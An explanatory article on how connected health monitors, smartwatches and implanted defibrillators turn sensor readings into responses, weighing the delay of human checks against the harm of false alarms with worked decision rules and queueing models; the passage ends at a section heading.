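# Machine and Human Decisions in Responding to Health Events Detected by Connected Monitors

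## How a connected monitor turns a reading into a response

A connected monitoring system consists of sensors on, in or near a patient that send readings to software or people elsewhere, or act on the readings directly. Examples include heart implants, insulin pumps, smartwatches, fall sensors in the home and bedside monitors in hospitals. These systems are designed to detect events, which are changes in health that may need a response, such as a cardiac arrest, a fall or worsening heart failure. When the software finds signs of an event, it can issue an alert, which is a message that the event may be happening. It can also start an automated response, which is an action that no person has approved in that instance, such as an implant shocking a heart back into rhythm or a watch phoning for an ambulance.

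People disagree about how far such automation should go, mostly because of time. A person who reviews an alert can stop a mistaken response, but the review takes anywhere from seconds to hours, and some patients need help sooner.

### One collapse, step by step

Suppose a sixty-year-old woman who lives alone has a cardiac arrest in her kitchen. Her heart stops pumping blood, and she loses consciousness within seconds. She is wearing a Google smartwatch and had earlier turned on a feature designed for this emergency. Shah and Sunshine (2025), two of the researchers who built the feature, explain how it works in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*.

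The watch first shines green light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which varies with each heartbeat as blood fills the wrist. A motion sensor runs at the same time. Both sensors are normally already on to measure heart rate and count steps, so the monitoring uses little extra battery.

The watch then checks for a loss of pulse in three stages, all of which must indicate one. First, the pulsing part of the light signal must drop suddenly while the arm goes still. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse is gone. Finally, the watch turns on additional lights and detectors to look for a pulse too weak for the ordinary sensor. The sequence should take less than a minute.

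The next step is a check, in which a person or software confirms or rejects an alert before the response. Here the wearer can reject it. According to Google's help page, the watch vibrates and shows a full-screen question for about 15 seconds, which the wearer can dismiss by tapping the screen or moving their arm. If the wearer does neither, a loud countdown of about 20 seconds begins, and only a tap can cancel it. Shah and Sunshine report that in one validation study the check-in appeared 16 times and responsive wearers cleared it 15 times. The woman in the kitchen doesn't tap or move her arm, so after about 35 seconds the watch proceeds to the next step.

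The feature's only response is to call emergency services, so Google's designers made that choice long before the collapse. The call handler hears an automated message that gives the location and reports a suspected loss of pulse and an unresponsive wearer, then decides what help to send.

If the call gets through, an ambulance crew carries out the response. A weak mobile signal, a flat battery or a phone out of Bluetooth range can each prevent the call. The last step is follow-up, when the crew and the hospital find out what was wrong and Google keeps the heart-rate and movement data from the detection. Google also invites wearers who cancelled a check-in to give feedback, which is one of the few ways a developer learns about false alerts.

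Miller (2026), in *Man credits Apple Watch with saving his life after collapsing at home*, recounts a similar real case. Mohammad Islam of Cincinnati stayed off work feeling short of breath and collapsed while taking out the trash. He came round on the ground, unable to get up, and then heard sirens. His watch had detected the fall and called for help, but it had not detected the cause, which was blood clots in his lungs.

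Either a person or a machine can make the decision at each step between a reading and a response. The woman in the kitchen partly decided that an ambulance should come when she switched the feature on. Software alone detected that her pulse had gone. She did not respond to its check, so the call went ahead, and a call handler dispatched the crew. Google had also decided to exclude anyone under 22 and people whom clinicians have identified as being at high risk of sudden cardiac death, so some of the people most likely to have a cardiac arrest fall outside the feature's intended use.

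Even the fully automated part depends on decisions people made in advance. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 82-year-old man who wore a smartwatch as he died in intensive care after doctors had withdrawn life support. The researchers later ran their algorithm on the recording. His heartbeat faded over about three minutes, and the algorithm registered an arrest while the line in his artery still showed faint pulsations, at a mean pressure of 9 mmHg. The researchers consider that the right moment, because waiting for a complete stop would waste time that could be used for treatment. They also accept that earlier detection brings more false alarms, so whoever sets the smallest pulse that counts as a heartbeat is choosing between faster detection and fewer false alarms for every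 future wearer.

### Four functions and four arrangements

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides this work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The watch acquires and analyses information without help, then decides to call for help unless the wearer objects. It automates only a small part of the action, the phone call, and leaves resuscitation to people.

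The model also includes a procedure for choosing the degree of automation. As *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises it, the designer takes one function, proposes a level of automation, and asks how that level would affect the human operator's workload, awareness of the situation, skill, and temptation to stop paying attention. After adjusting the level, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do, then repeats the process for the other functions. This procedure suits a hospital ward better than a home, because bad automation can erode a nurse's vigilance and skills, whereas the choice for an unconscious person living alone depends almost entirely on reliability and the harm an error would do.

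The best-known scale of automation is older still. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about remotely controlled underwater vehicles, and *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applies it to medicine. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, or recommends one, and the person chooses. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upward it acts on its own, and the levels differ in how much it tells anyone, down to nothing at level 10.

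For health devices, four arrangements are enough.

- The machine informs. The Embrace2 wristband detects seizures and notifies users, an example from Nazir, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence assisted acute patient journey*. What happens next is up to whoever reads the notification.
- The machine recommends and a person approves. Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch flags patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a physician confirms the diagnosis before treating. Nazir and colleagues cite an early analysis in which the tool detected sepsis a median of five hours before the patient deteriorated, so there is room for a second opinion.
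- The machine acts after a time-limited veto, meaning that it goes ahead unless someone stops it within a set time. The watch in the kitchen works this way, with a veto of 35 seconds.
- The machine acts and reports afterwards. A closed loop is a device that measures, decides and treats in a repeating cycle without waiting for a person. The Bionic Pancreas, which treats diabetes, is the example that McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, give. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), which detects dangerous heart rhythms and treats them with pacing or a shock, is another.

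US medical billing rules now include nearly the same ladder. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US clinicians use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, classifies software by its output and the role that output plays in care. Software that supplies data or a risk score without drawing a conclusion is "assistive" or "augmentative". Software that generates its own conclusions is "autonomous", at one of three levels. At Level I, a clinician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, there must be "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action". At Level III, the software starts treatment and continues unless a clinician steps in, and clinicians review its performance over many interventions. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the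 panel has accepted 43 codes that use these categories, including for insulin dosing, up from one in 2021.

Neither ladder distinguishes vetoes by what can be inferred when no one responds. A countdown is a good check when a watch is waiting for its wearer, because a conscious person would probably have tapped the screen, so silence is evidence that the wearer is unconscious. It is a poor check when a hospital system is waiting for a physician, who may agree with the system or may be in another room.

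A device can also move between levels of automation. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an analysis of European data protection law, describes partly automated systems that make the medical decision but ask for human input in some cases. Much then depends on which cases the software passes to a person.

### Measuring right and wrong alerts

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it detects. Specificity is the share of harmless cases in which it raises no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are real events, and it matters most to whoever has to answer those alerts.

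A very good detector can still have a poor positive predictive value. Somani and Rogers (2024), in *Just in time*, discuss an algorithm for wrist-worn sensors that detected cardiac arrest with 98% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Apply those rates to 100,000 recordings, 100 of which contain an arrest (an invented proportion, far higher than in ordinary life):

| | Arrest | No arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
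| Alert | 98 | 100 | 198 |
| No alert | 2 | 99,800 | 99,802 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is 98 out of 100 and specificity is 99,800 out of 99,900. Only 98 of the 198 alerts are real, a positive predictive value of 49%. The other 100 are false alarms, meaning alerts when no event needing a response is happening. If the wearers were healthier and only 10 of the recordings contained an arrest, the same detector would still produce about 100 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would fall to roughly 9%.

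The two arrests in the "no alert" row are missed warnings. A warning also counts as missed if the system detects the event but doesn't pass it on, or if nobody acts on it in time, though the table can't show these cases. McFarlane and colleagues point out that, for the patient, an alarm a clinician never notices does as much harm as one that never sounded.

Specificity is also an awkward measure for a device that runs all day, because it is unclear whether one "harmless case" is a minute, a night or some other period. Developers often count false alarms per year of wear instead. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 user-years.

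Sensitivity and specificity can also be measured for people. Some watches can record an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and check it for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reported a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94% for the software, compared with 96% and 95% for people reading the traces. The human readers therefore caught most of what the software missed, without raising more false alarms. Human review takes time, but atrial fibrillation can usually wait.

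### How fast each emergency moves

In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% for every minute without resuscitation, according to Shah and Sunshine. Somani and Rogers give a figure of nearly 18% for every minute of delay in defibrillation, the shock that restarts a normal rhythm. The two figures measure different delays, but at either rate a five-minute check is hardly worth doing.

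People who have a cardiac arrest alone are far less likely to survive. Van den Beuken and colleagues note that no bystander is present in about half of arrests outside hospital. In Seattle and the surrounding county, according to Shah and Sunshine, 20% of people survive a witnessed arrest and 4% survive an unwitnessed one. They treat the 16-point gap as a rough guide to what automatic detection might gain, equivalent to one life for about every six arrests it turns from unwitnessed to witnessed. That looks optimistic, because a bystander can start chest compressions as well as call for help, while a watch can only call. Other emergencies that stop the circulation or breathing are similarly urgent, and watchmakers are starting to address those too. Kollat (2026), in *Your Pixel Watch 4 just got a cool new feature*, reports on a watch that calls for help when the wearer stops breathing.

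Low blood sugar in someone who takes insulin usually develops over minutes to hours. A glucose sensor can show the fall while the person still feels well, when the remedy is something sweet and there is time to check with them. As the level drops further, the brain runs short of fuel and the wearer becomes confused and may pass out, so checking with them becomes less reliable as the danger grows.

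Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, tends to worsen over days or longer. Fluid builds up, weight rises and breathing gets harder. A nurse can check the readings in the morning, phone the patient at lunchtime and ask a physician to change the dose that afternoon. Waiting for a human check does almost no harm here, and the more likely failure is that nobody looks at the readings.

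### The people who decide

The wearer is the nearest person and the easiest to check with, and is often the only one who knows that a detected "fall" was a dropped watch. A relative who receives an alert by phone may know the patient's habits and have a key to the patient's home, but may also be asleep or at work, and has no one scheduled to take over.

In hospitals, a nurse is usually the first person to decide how to respond to an alarm. McFarlane and colleagues, some of whom worked for the monitor manufacturer Philips, cite studies that counted 96 to 350 alarms per bed per day, of which 80 to 99.4% were false or needed no action. A nurse on an American acute ward looks after about five to seven patients. Even at the lowest rate, five beds produce 20 alarms an hour. This predictably leads to alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker reaction to alerts after many that needed no action.

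An experiment with sixteen nurses shows how long it can take to get a busy person's attention. They worked four at a time on a mock ward, each caring for five simulated patients. The median response time to an important alarm was 8.12 minutes with the usual equipment and 3.27 minutes with a wearable aid that made it easier to see what each alarm was about. An eight-minute delay is trivial in heart failure, but in cardiac arrest it removes most of the patient's chance of survival.

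Physicians typically get involved later, to confirm a diagnosis or change a treatment, though they may also have set the thresholds that triggered the alert. Some hospitals and companies run a monitoring centre, where clinicians or technicians read incoming alerts and arrange the response. McFarlane and colleagues judge this human triage (sorting alerts by urgency) to be effective because people can use context that the software lacks, but they list labour costs, tired operators and unclear responsibility for the patient as drawbacks. Many hospitals that own a central station do not staff it around the clock.

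Outside hospital, the emergency dispatcher makes the last decision before help sets off. Dispatchers normally question the caller, but when a watch places the call, there may be nobody on the line to answer. Google's developers consulted emergency services across North America about what the automated message should contain, and it states that a wearable device, not a person, detected the emergency. The dispatcher must judge how much weight to give that.

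## Weighing the delay of a check against the harm of a false alarm

A dispatcher who hears a recorded message from a watch can send an ambulance at once or spend time finding out whether anything is wrong. Every check involves the same trade. It prevents some needless responses, and it delays the response to every real event. Six quantities decide whether that is worthwhile:

- p is the chance that an alert is real (the positive predictive value).
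- L is the harm that the delay does in a real event.
- M is the harm of missing a real event altogether.
- F is the harm of a false response, meaning a response when no event needs one.
- c is the share of false alarms that the check stops.
- m is the share of real events that the check wrongly stops.

If the system acts at once on every alert, real events get the fastest possible response, so we use that as the baseline and count their harm as zero. An alert is false with probability 1 − p, and each false alarm causes harm F, so the average harm per alert is (1 − p)F.

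Now suppose someone checks each alert first. They pass on a real event with chance 1 − m, and the delay causes harm L. They wrongly dismiss it with chance m, which causes harm M. A false alarm gets past the check with chance 1 − c and causes harm F. If p is the chance that an alert is real, the average harm per alert is now p[(1 − m)L + mM] + (1 − p)(1 − c)F.

Some false responses happen under either policy and cancel out. Checking first is therefore better when

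(1 − p)cF > p[(1 − m)L + mM]

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. Only the ratios between L, M and F matter, so all three can be measured in any shared unit.

### The rule with numbers in it

Suppose M = 100, L = 15 and F = 1, so that missing an event is a hundred times as bad as a needless response. Suppose also that the check stops the response to 90% of false alarms (c = 0.9) and 2% of real events (m = 0.02). These values are invented but not unreasonable for a cardiac arrest. If survival falls by 7 to 10% a minute and M stands for the whole chance of survival, L = 15 corresponds to a delay of about two minutes.

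For each real event, the check then causes an average harm of 0.98 × 15 + 0.02 × 100 = 16.7. The last row below shows a slow event, such as worsening heart failure, with L = 0.1 and M = 10.

| Event | p | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.167 | Check first |
| Fast | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.835 | Almost equal |
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.720 | 3.340 | Act at once |
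| Slow | 0.20 | 0.720 | 0.060 | Check first |

The two sides are equal when p = cF / [cF + (1 − m)L + mM]. This threshold is 5.1% for the fast event and 75% for the slow one. So when an event is fast and a false response does little harm, acting without asking can be the right choice even if nine out of ten alarms are false.

In the fast case, delay accounts for nearly all the harm from checking (14.7 of the 16.7), so a more accurate checker hardly helps. Even a perfect one, which screened out every false alarm and no real event, would raise the break-even point only from 5.1% to 6.3%, while halving the delay would raise it to 8.8%. In the slow case, the check does about twice as much harm by wrongly screening out real events as by delay, so it makes sense to take longer and check more accurately.

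### Published versions of the rule

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace the reasoning to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes by weighing correct forecasts against false ones. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the approach into medicine in 1975, and in 1980 they derived two thresholds for a doctor who has a test available. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

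The upper threshold is nearly the act-or-check rule. In the symbols used here, Böttcher and Felder's version is (cF − h) / (cF + mM), where h is the harm and cost of the test itself. They apply h to everyone who has the test, which suits a biopsy, but the delay of an emergency check harms only the people who have an emergency, so L has to be multiplied by p. Leaving delay out altogether would raise the fast event's break-even point from 5.1% to 31%, and a monitoring centre that followed it would check alerts that it should act on.

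With the same numbers, ignoring an alert does less harm than checking it if the probability p that it is real is below about 0.12%, or one real event in roughly 830 alerts, so alerts below this lower threshold shouldn't go to anyone.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same kind of calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method requires the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of correct and incorrect decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. To account for the delay of a slow but accurate person, the calculation would have to assign a lower value to that person's correct decisions.

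Decision analyses of actual alarm settings are less common. Conway, Jungquist and colleagues studied alarms for apnoea, a pause in breathing, in patients whom nurses had sedated for heart procedures (*Predicting Prolonged Apnea During Nurse-Administered Procedural Sedation*, 2021). Some clinicians set the monitor to alarm after 15 seconds without a breath, and others after 30. The longer wait is a check, because many pauses end on their own. Of 384 pauses that lasted at least 15 seconds, 180 went on past 30, so p at 15 seconds was 47%.

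The researchers trained software to predict at 15 seconds which pauses would last. It predicted poorly, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then compared policies by net benefit, which is based on the number of true alarms minus a weighted number of false ones. The weight depends on a clinician's threshold, the lowest probability of a lasting pause at which they would want an alarm. At a threshold of 25%, a false alarm counts a third as much as a true one, and at 75% it counts three times as much. At thresholds of 30 to 50%, the software did better than always alarming at 15 seconds, but at 70 to 80% it did worse than waiting for 30 seconds.

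Net benefit in this form has no term for L. It therefore counts no harm when a patient who has stopped breathing waits another 15 seconds for the alarm, which makes the waiting policy look better than it is. The size of this bias depends on the patient. Conway and colleagues note that blood oxygen takes longer to fall when the patient is receiving more oxygen, so the same 15 seconds can harm one patient but not another.

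### What can be measured and what has to be judged

Anyone who follows up every alert can measure p, c and m. In the Google watch's validation study, c was about 94% across 16 check-ins, which is a very small sample.

A 2015 competition produced better figures for software checks. Entrants wrote programs to recognise false alarms among 1,250 intensive care recordings that the bedside monitor had labelled as one of five dangerous heart rhythms. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the winners suppressed 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the real ones. With 30 more seconds of recording, they suppressed 80% of the false alarms and 1% of the real ones. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* gives the recording lengths as five minutes for the instant version of the task and five and a half for the delayed one.

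With M at 100, the instant check causes 8 units of harm per real event, all from wrongly silenced alarms. If survival falls by 7 to 10% a minute, the delayed check, which takes half a minute longer, causes between 4.5 and 6 units, so waiting is better as long as more than about 4% of the alarms are real. But if the patient needs a defibrillator and survival falls by 18% a minute, the delayed check causes 9.9 units and the instant one is better. The choice of software therefore depends on how fast the patient's chance of survival falls, which is separate from how well the software reads a heart trace.

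Researchers can also partly measure M. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* (Holmes, Williams and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the system leads to 0.027 fewer serious events and 0.0287 more quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) per patient, or about one QALY for each event avoided. One QALY is a year in full health. One of the authors works for Philips, which makes the system. If M is one QALY and F is a hundredth of M, a false response does as much harm as losing nearly four days of healthy life. That far overstates the harm of a mistaken phone call and may understate the harm of a wrong dose of a dangerous drug.

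F is the hardest to determine, partly because it depends on where the patient is. In a hospital, a nurse can walk over and look. In *Hospital Is Not the Home*, Wilkes, Kramer and colleagues (2024) point out that a false alarm at home may mean waking the patient or a carer, or sending a paramedic for nothing. All of them work for Best Buy Health, which sells home monitoring. They describe a cancer programme in which 670 alarms led nurses to make 1,102 calls, most of them outside clinic hours. The calls can be counted, but how many families it is acceptable to wake for one earlier rescue is a value judgement, and people will differ. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes treatment thresholds that vary with the weight individual clinicians and patients give to risks and benefits, and reports no consensus on how to set them.

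Some designers do state their judgement. *Design of the DETECT project*, which describes a wristband that detects cardiac arrest, justifies high sensitivity by saying that the device is for patients in whom missing an arrest "is not acceptable". Taken literally, that makes M infinite and rules out any check that ever stopped an alarm for a real event. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* takes a more workable position, which is to put sensitivity first but keep specificity as high as possible so that false alarms don't overburden ambulance services or distress users.

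More often the judgement is implicit in a threshold. If no check is available, acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, so the threshold chosen for p implies a ratio of M to F. *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* offers two alarm thresholds for the same intensive-care software. An alarm at a 2.1% risk of death catches 85.7% of the cases and flags 29% of patient days. An alarm at 20% catches 43.7% and flags 4.5%. The lower threshold implies that a miss is about 47 times as bad as a false alarm, and the higher one implies four times. The researchers set both by maximising standard statistical scores, which do not take into account how bad either mistake is.

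Hospitals may also set thresholds by how many alerts their staff can handle. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a paper on alerts for end-of-life care, treats flagging 5 to 20% of patients as a reasonable workload. At 10%, the models it tests would produce about six alerts a day, and staff would answer between 5.4 and 10.9 alerts for each patient who benefited. This approach is practical, but a hospital with fewer nurses is in effect accepting more missed events.

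### How a queue lengthens the check

So far L has been a fixed number. For a human check it isn't, because the reviewer may be busy with someone else's alert.

Suppose one nurse at a monitoring centre can handle 12 alerts an hour, or one every five minutes on average. Alerts arrive at random, handling times vary at random, and the nurse takes them in order. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, use this model for radiologists reading scans. Call the load ρ, meaning arrivals divided by capacity. The average number of alerts waiting or in progress is ρ / (1 − ρ). By Little's law, a general result about queues, that number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each alert spends in the system. Putting the two together gives

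average time from arrival to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a nurse can handle 12 alerts an hour and 10 arrive, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its handling is 1/(12 − 10) of an hour, or 30 minutes. With 6 arrivals it is 10 minutes. If four of the ten hourly alerts were false alarms, a detector that avoided them would get real events answered 20 minutes sooner on average, without the nurse working faster.

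A longer wait can reverse whether it is better to act or check. At p = 0.01, checking the fast event was clearly better when the check took about two minutes. After a 30-minute wait, a cardiac arrest is effectively missed, so L rises to 100 and the harm caused by checking rises from 0.167 to 1.0. That exceeds the 0.891 of harm that checking prevents, so acting at once is now better. A designer who measures the delay only during quiet periods will therefore choose the wrong policy for busy ones.

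Uneven work makes the wait longer still. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, give a more general formula, in which the wait before handling begins is

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + v) / 2] × average handling time

Here v measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). In the example v is 1, so the nurse reaches an alert after 25 minutes on average and needs five more to deal with it. If every alert took exactly five minutes, the average wait would be 12.5 minutes. If most were quick but a few took much longer, so that v was 3, the average wait would be 50 minutes. Software that speeds up the typical review can therefore lengthen the queue if its occasional mistakes lead to long, complicated cases.

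Their model is of office work in general, not medicine, but it also bears on monitoring. Time spent on one item delays the others, so a sensible reviewer with a long queue examines fewer items and spends less time on each. In one of their worked cases, when risky items became more common, the risk at which an item was worth examining rose from about 11% to 33%. Skipping checks is then the best available use of the reviewer's time, not a sign of laziness or overtrust. As a result, c and m may be much worse on days when many patients are ill at once than they were in a calm trial.

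A software filter placed before the reviewers shortens their queue. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) models the tradeoff, in which stricter filtering reduces the number of reviewers needed but discards more of the cases they should have seen.

### Harm to other patients

The rule counts the harm to one patient at a time, but false alarms also harm other people by delaying their care. In the nurse's queue, going from ten alerts an hour to eleven would raise the average time from 30 minutes to 60 for everybody, while going from six to seven would raise it only from 10 minutes to 12. For both nurses and ambulances, F therefore has to include other people's delays, and it grows steeply as the service fills up.

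A system that acts at once sends ambulance crews to false alarms. Checking first shifts that work to reviewers, who must also check every real event. Whether this is an improvement depends on which group has time to spare.

Answering the most urgent alerts first helps some patients at the expense of others. Nino, Claudio and colleagues (2020), in *Coupling Wearable Devices and Decision Theory in the United States Emergency Department*, describe how taking people in order of arrival can leave someone waiting behind a patient who is less ill. Thompson and colleagues calculated that when software moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue, patients with the disease wait about two minutes less with one radiologist at 30% load, and about an hour less at 80% load.

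*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) examines how moving some patients ahead in the queue delays others. The study, from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these devices, simulated a radiologist reading brain scans with software that looked for one kind of stroke, a blocked large artery. Patients with a different emergency, bleeding under the skull's lining, had to wait longer. When the software wrongly flagged about 20% of scans, their extra wait was under 15 minutes. With more false flags, it grew to about 50 minutes, while the benefit to patients with blocked arteries shrank. Adding software to detect the bleeding fixed the problem for that group, but patients with another type of bleed that no software was looking for then waited much longer. Nobody has yet confirmed the multi-device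 results in a working clinic. Still, a trial that followed only the patients a device was built for would miss this harm.

### When nobody knows p

A detector's p depends on who wears it. For the cardiac-arrest detector in the earlier table, p was 49% in one group and 9% in another. In a third group, where arrests were ten times rarer than in the second, it would be about 1%. Using the fast event's numbers, the system should act at once for the first two groups and check first for the third, even though the device is the same.

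The rule still works when p is uncertain, because the average harm changes linearly with p. If an alert is equally likely to come from a group where p is 0.01 or one where it is 0.20, the average of 0.105 gives the right decision, which is to act. Knowing which group the wearer belongs to makes the harm much smaller. Acting on every alert causes an average harm of 0.90 per alert, while acting for the high-risk group and checking for the low-risk group causes 0.53. Recording the wearer's risk group in the medical record could therefore reduce harm more than improving the sensor.

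The probability of a real event may be correlated with the harms. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes the classic model, in which they are independent, from cases in which they are not. For example, a frail patient may be more likely both to have a real event and to die from a delay. In that case, averaging the probability of a real event (p) and the harm of a delay (L) separately over all patients understates the harm of checking.

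Even what counts as a real event can be unclear. Wilkes and colleagues describe a man in his nineties, at home with a skin infection, whose monitor showed low oxygen during the night. A nurse phoned his carer, who woke him and sat him up, and his oxygen recovered. The reading was accurate, and a sleep study later confirmed sleep apnoea, but Wilkes and colleagues doubt that finding it changed his prognosis. Whether that alert counts towards p depends on whether "real" means that the reading was right or that he was better off for the response.

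### Responses that cannot be undone

The rule covers two choices, acting and checking first. If a response can be stopped partway, a third choice is to start it and check while it is under way. An ambulance can set off while someone phones the patient, and turn back if the patient answers and is fine.

Suppose that a recall comes soon enough for a false response to do only 30% of its usual harm. Real events then suffer no delay, although the check still wrongly recalls 2% of them. With the other numbers as before, the average harm per alert is:

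| p | Act at once | Check first | Act, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.42 | 0.70 |

At p = 0.05, where acting immediately and checking first caused almost equal harm, starting the response while checking cuts the harm in half. Checking first remains better only when alerts are very rarely real. So if a response can be reversed, that is a strong reason to let a machine begin it, provided that somebody can actually call it off.

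The next best option is a chance to cancel before anything irreversible happens. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* reports three false alerts from a wrist sensor, lasting 57, 120 and 139 seconds, and suggests two remedies. One is to make the detector wait longer, but outlasting all three alerts would take more than two minutes, which in a real arrest means a loss of 16 to 23 on the scale used here. The other is to let the wearer cancel before the device alerts the emergency services. The Google watch allows this with a 35-second countdown, which in a real arrest means a loss of about 4 to 6.

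An electric shock or an injected drug can't be undone, so F is larger. Raising F from 1 to 20 moves the fast event's break-even point from 5.1% to 52%. Doctors already reason this way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria treatment, which a doctor may start even when malaria isn't very probable, with chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, where doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis first.

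Waiting can also do irreversible harm, so an action's irreversibility is not always a reason to delay it. A patient whose heart has stopped pumping will die if a check takes too long. For an implanted defibrillator, the question is how many seconds it can wait for a dangerous rhythm to stop by itself, and a trial has tested longer delays. When heart failure worsens slowly, however, a physician can usually wait a day without losing any treatment options.

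## Implants and pumps that treat without asking

An ICD treats two dangerous rhythms that start in the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles. In ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles quiver and pump no blood, and the patient dies within minutes unless a shock stops the fibrillation. In ventricular tachycardia, they beat very fast but often still pump blood. Tachycardia may turn into fibrillation, last for hours or stop by itself after a few seconds, and it is impossible to tell from the first few beats which will happen.

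No person could approve each shock, because a patient in fibrillation loses consciousness within seconds. A clinician would have to receive the heart trace, read it and reply in about ten seconds, at any hour, for as long as the patient had the implant. Such shocks are also rare. *Artificial intelligence in ventricular arrhythmias and sudden cardiac death* (Antoun, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of ICD recipients who get an appropriate life-saving shock at under 5% a year. A physician therefore decides in advance who gets an ICD and programs when it should treat, and a clinic may read the device's record afterwards.

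### From heartbeat to shock

A wire in the heart, called a lead, picks up each beat, and the ICD measures the interval since the last one. The programming divides heart rates into zones, each with its own waiting time and treatments. The clinic in *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* (2026) uses three zones. Between 170 and 200 beats a minute, the device only records. Above 200, it treats if 30 of the last 40 intervals were that short, which takes about nine seconds. Above 250, it checks only the last eight intervals, because the patient's blood pressure may already be collapsing.

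Counting beats instead of seconds shortens the wait as the heart speeds up. Thirty beats take ten seconds at 180 beats a minute and six seconds at 300.

Rate alone can't separate dangerous rhythms from harmless ones. Exercise can push a healthy heartbeat into the treatment range, and so can atrial fibrillation, which starts in the upper chambers. In one early ICD trial, about half of the fast rhythms from above the ventricles exceeded 170 beats a minute, and a few reached 250. ICDs therefore apply further tests, mostly at rates below about 230:

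- Onset: exercise speeds the heart up gradually, while ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly.
- Regularity: atrial fibrillation produces uneven intervals, though they even out at high rates, which makes this test unreliable above 170.
- Upper and lower chambers: if the ventricles are beating faster than the upper chambers, the rhythm must come from the ventricles. This settles more than 80% of ventricular tachycardias, but the device needs a way to sense the upper chambers.
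- Shape: the device compares the electrical signal of each beat with a stored example of the patient's normal beat.

If a test wrongly classifies a dangerous rhythm as harmless, the ICD withholds treatment the patient needs. Some ICDs have a timer that overrides the tests if the fast rhythm continues. When researchers set one such timer to three minutes, the ICDs treated 10% of the harmless rhythms. Since harmless rhythms are much more common than dangerous ones, specialists usually advise leaving the timer off.

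The first treatment is often antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses slightly faster than the tachycardia. Many tachycardias are a wave of electricity circling a scar, and a well-timed pulse can reach part of the circuit before the wave does and block it. Patients usually feel no discomfort. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) cites a trial in which pacing stopped about three-quarters of tachycardias between 188 and 250 beats a minute. If pacing fails, the ICD charges its capacitor and delivers a shock. Many devices can pace while they charge, so trying pacing first barely delays the shock.

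Pacing can also make a patient worse. Medicom's *iATP shows promising results in the fast ventricular tachycardia zone* describes a version that adjusts its timing after each failed burst. This version stopped 92.1% of tachycardias in the slower treatment zone and 72.8% in the fastest, but the rhythm sped up in 4.4% of episodes, and reviewers linked about 11 of 23 fainting episodes to the pacing.

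The APPRAISE ATP trial tested whether one burst of pacing before a shock is better than a shock alone. Trying pacing first lowered the rate of first shocks by 28%, but according to the American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024), it did not reduce the total number of shocks over five years. Healio (2024) adds that the pacing group had more clusters of repeated arrhythmias and more deaths, though the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. Pacing first therefore seems useful for postponing a painful shock, but the trial gives no evidence that it prolongs life.

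### MADIT-RIT: acting fast against waiting

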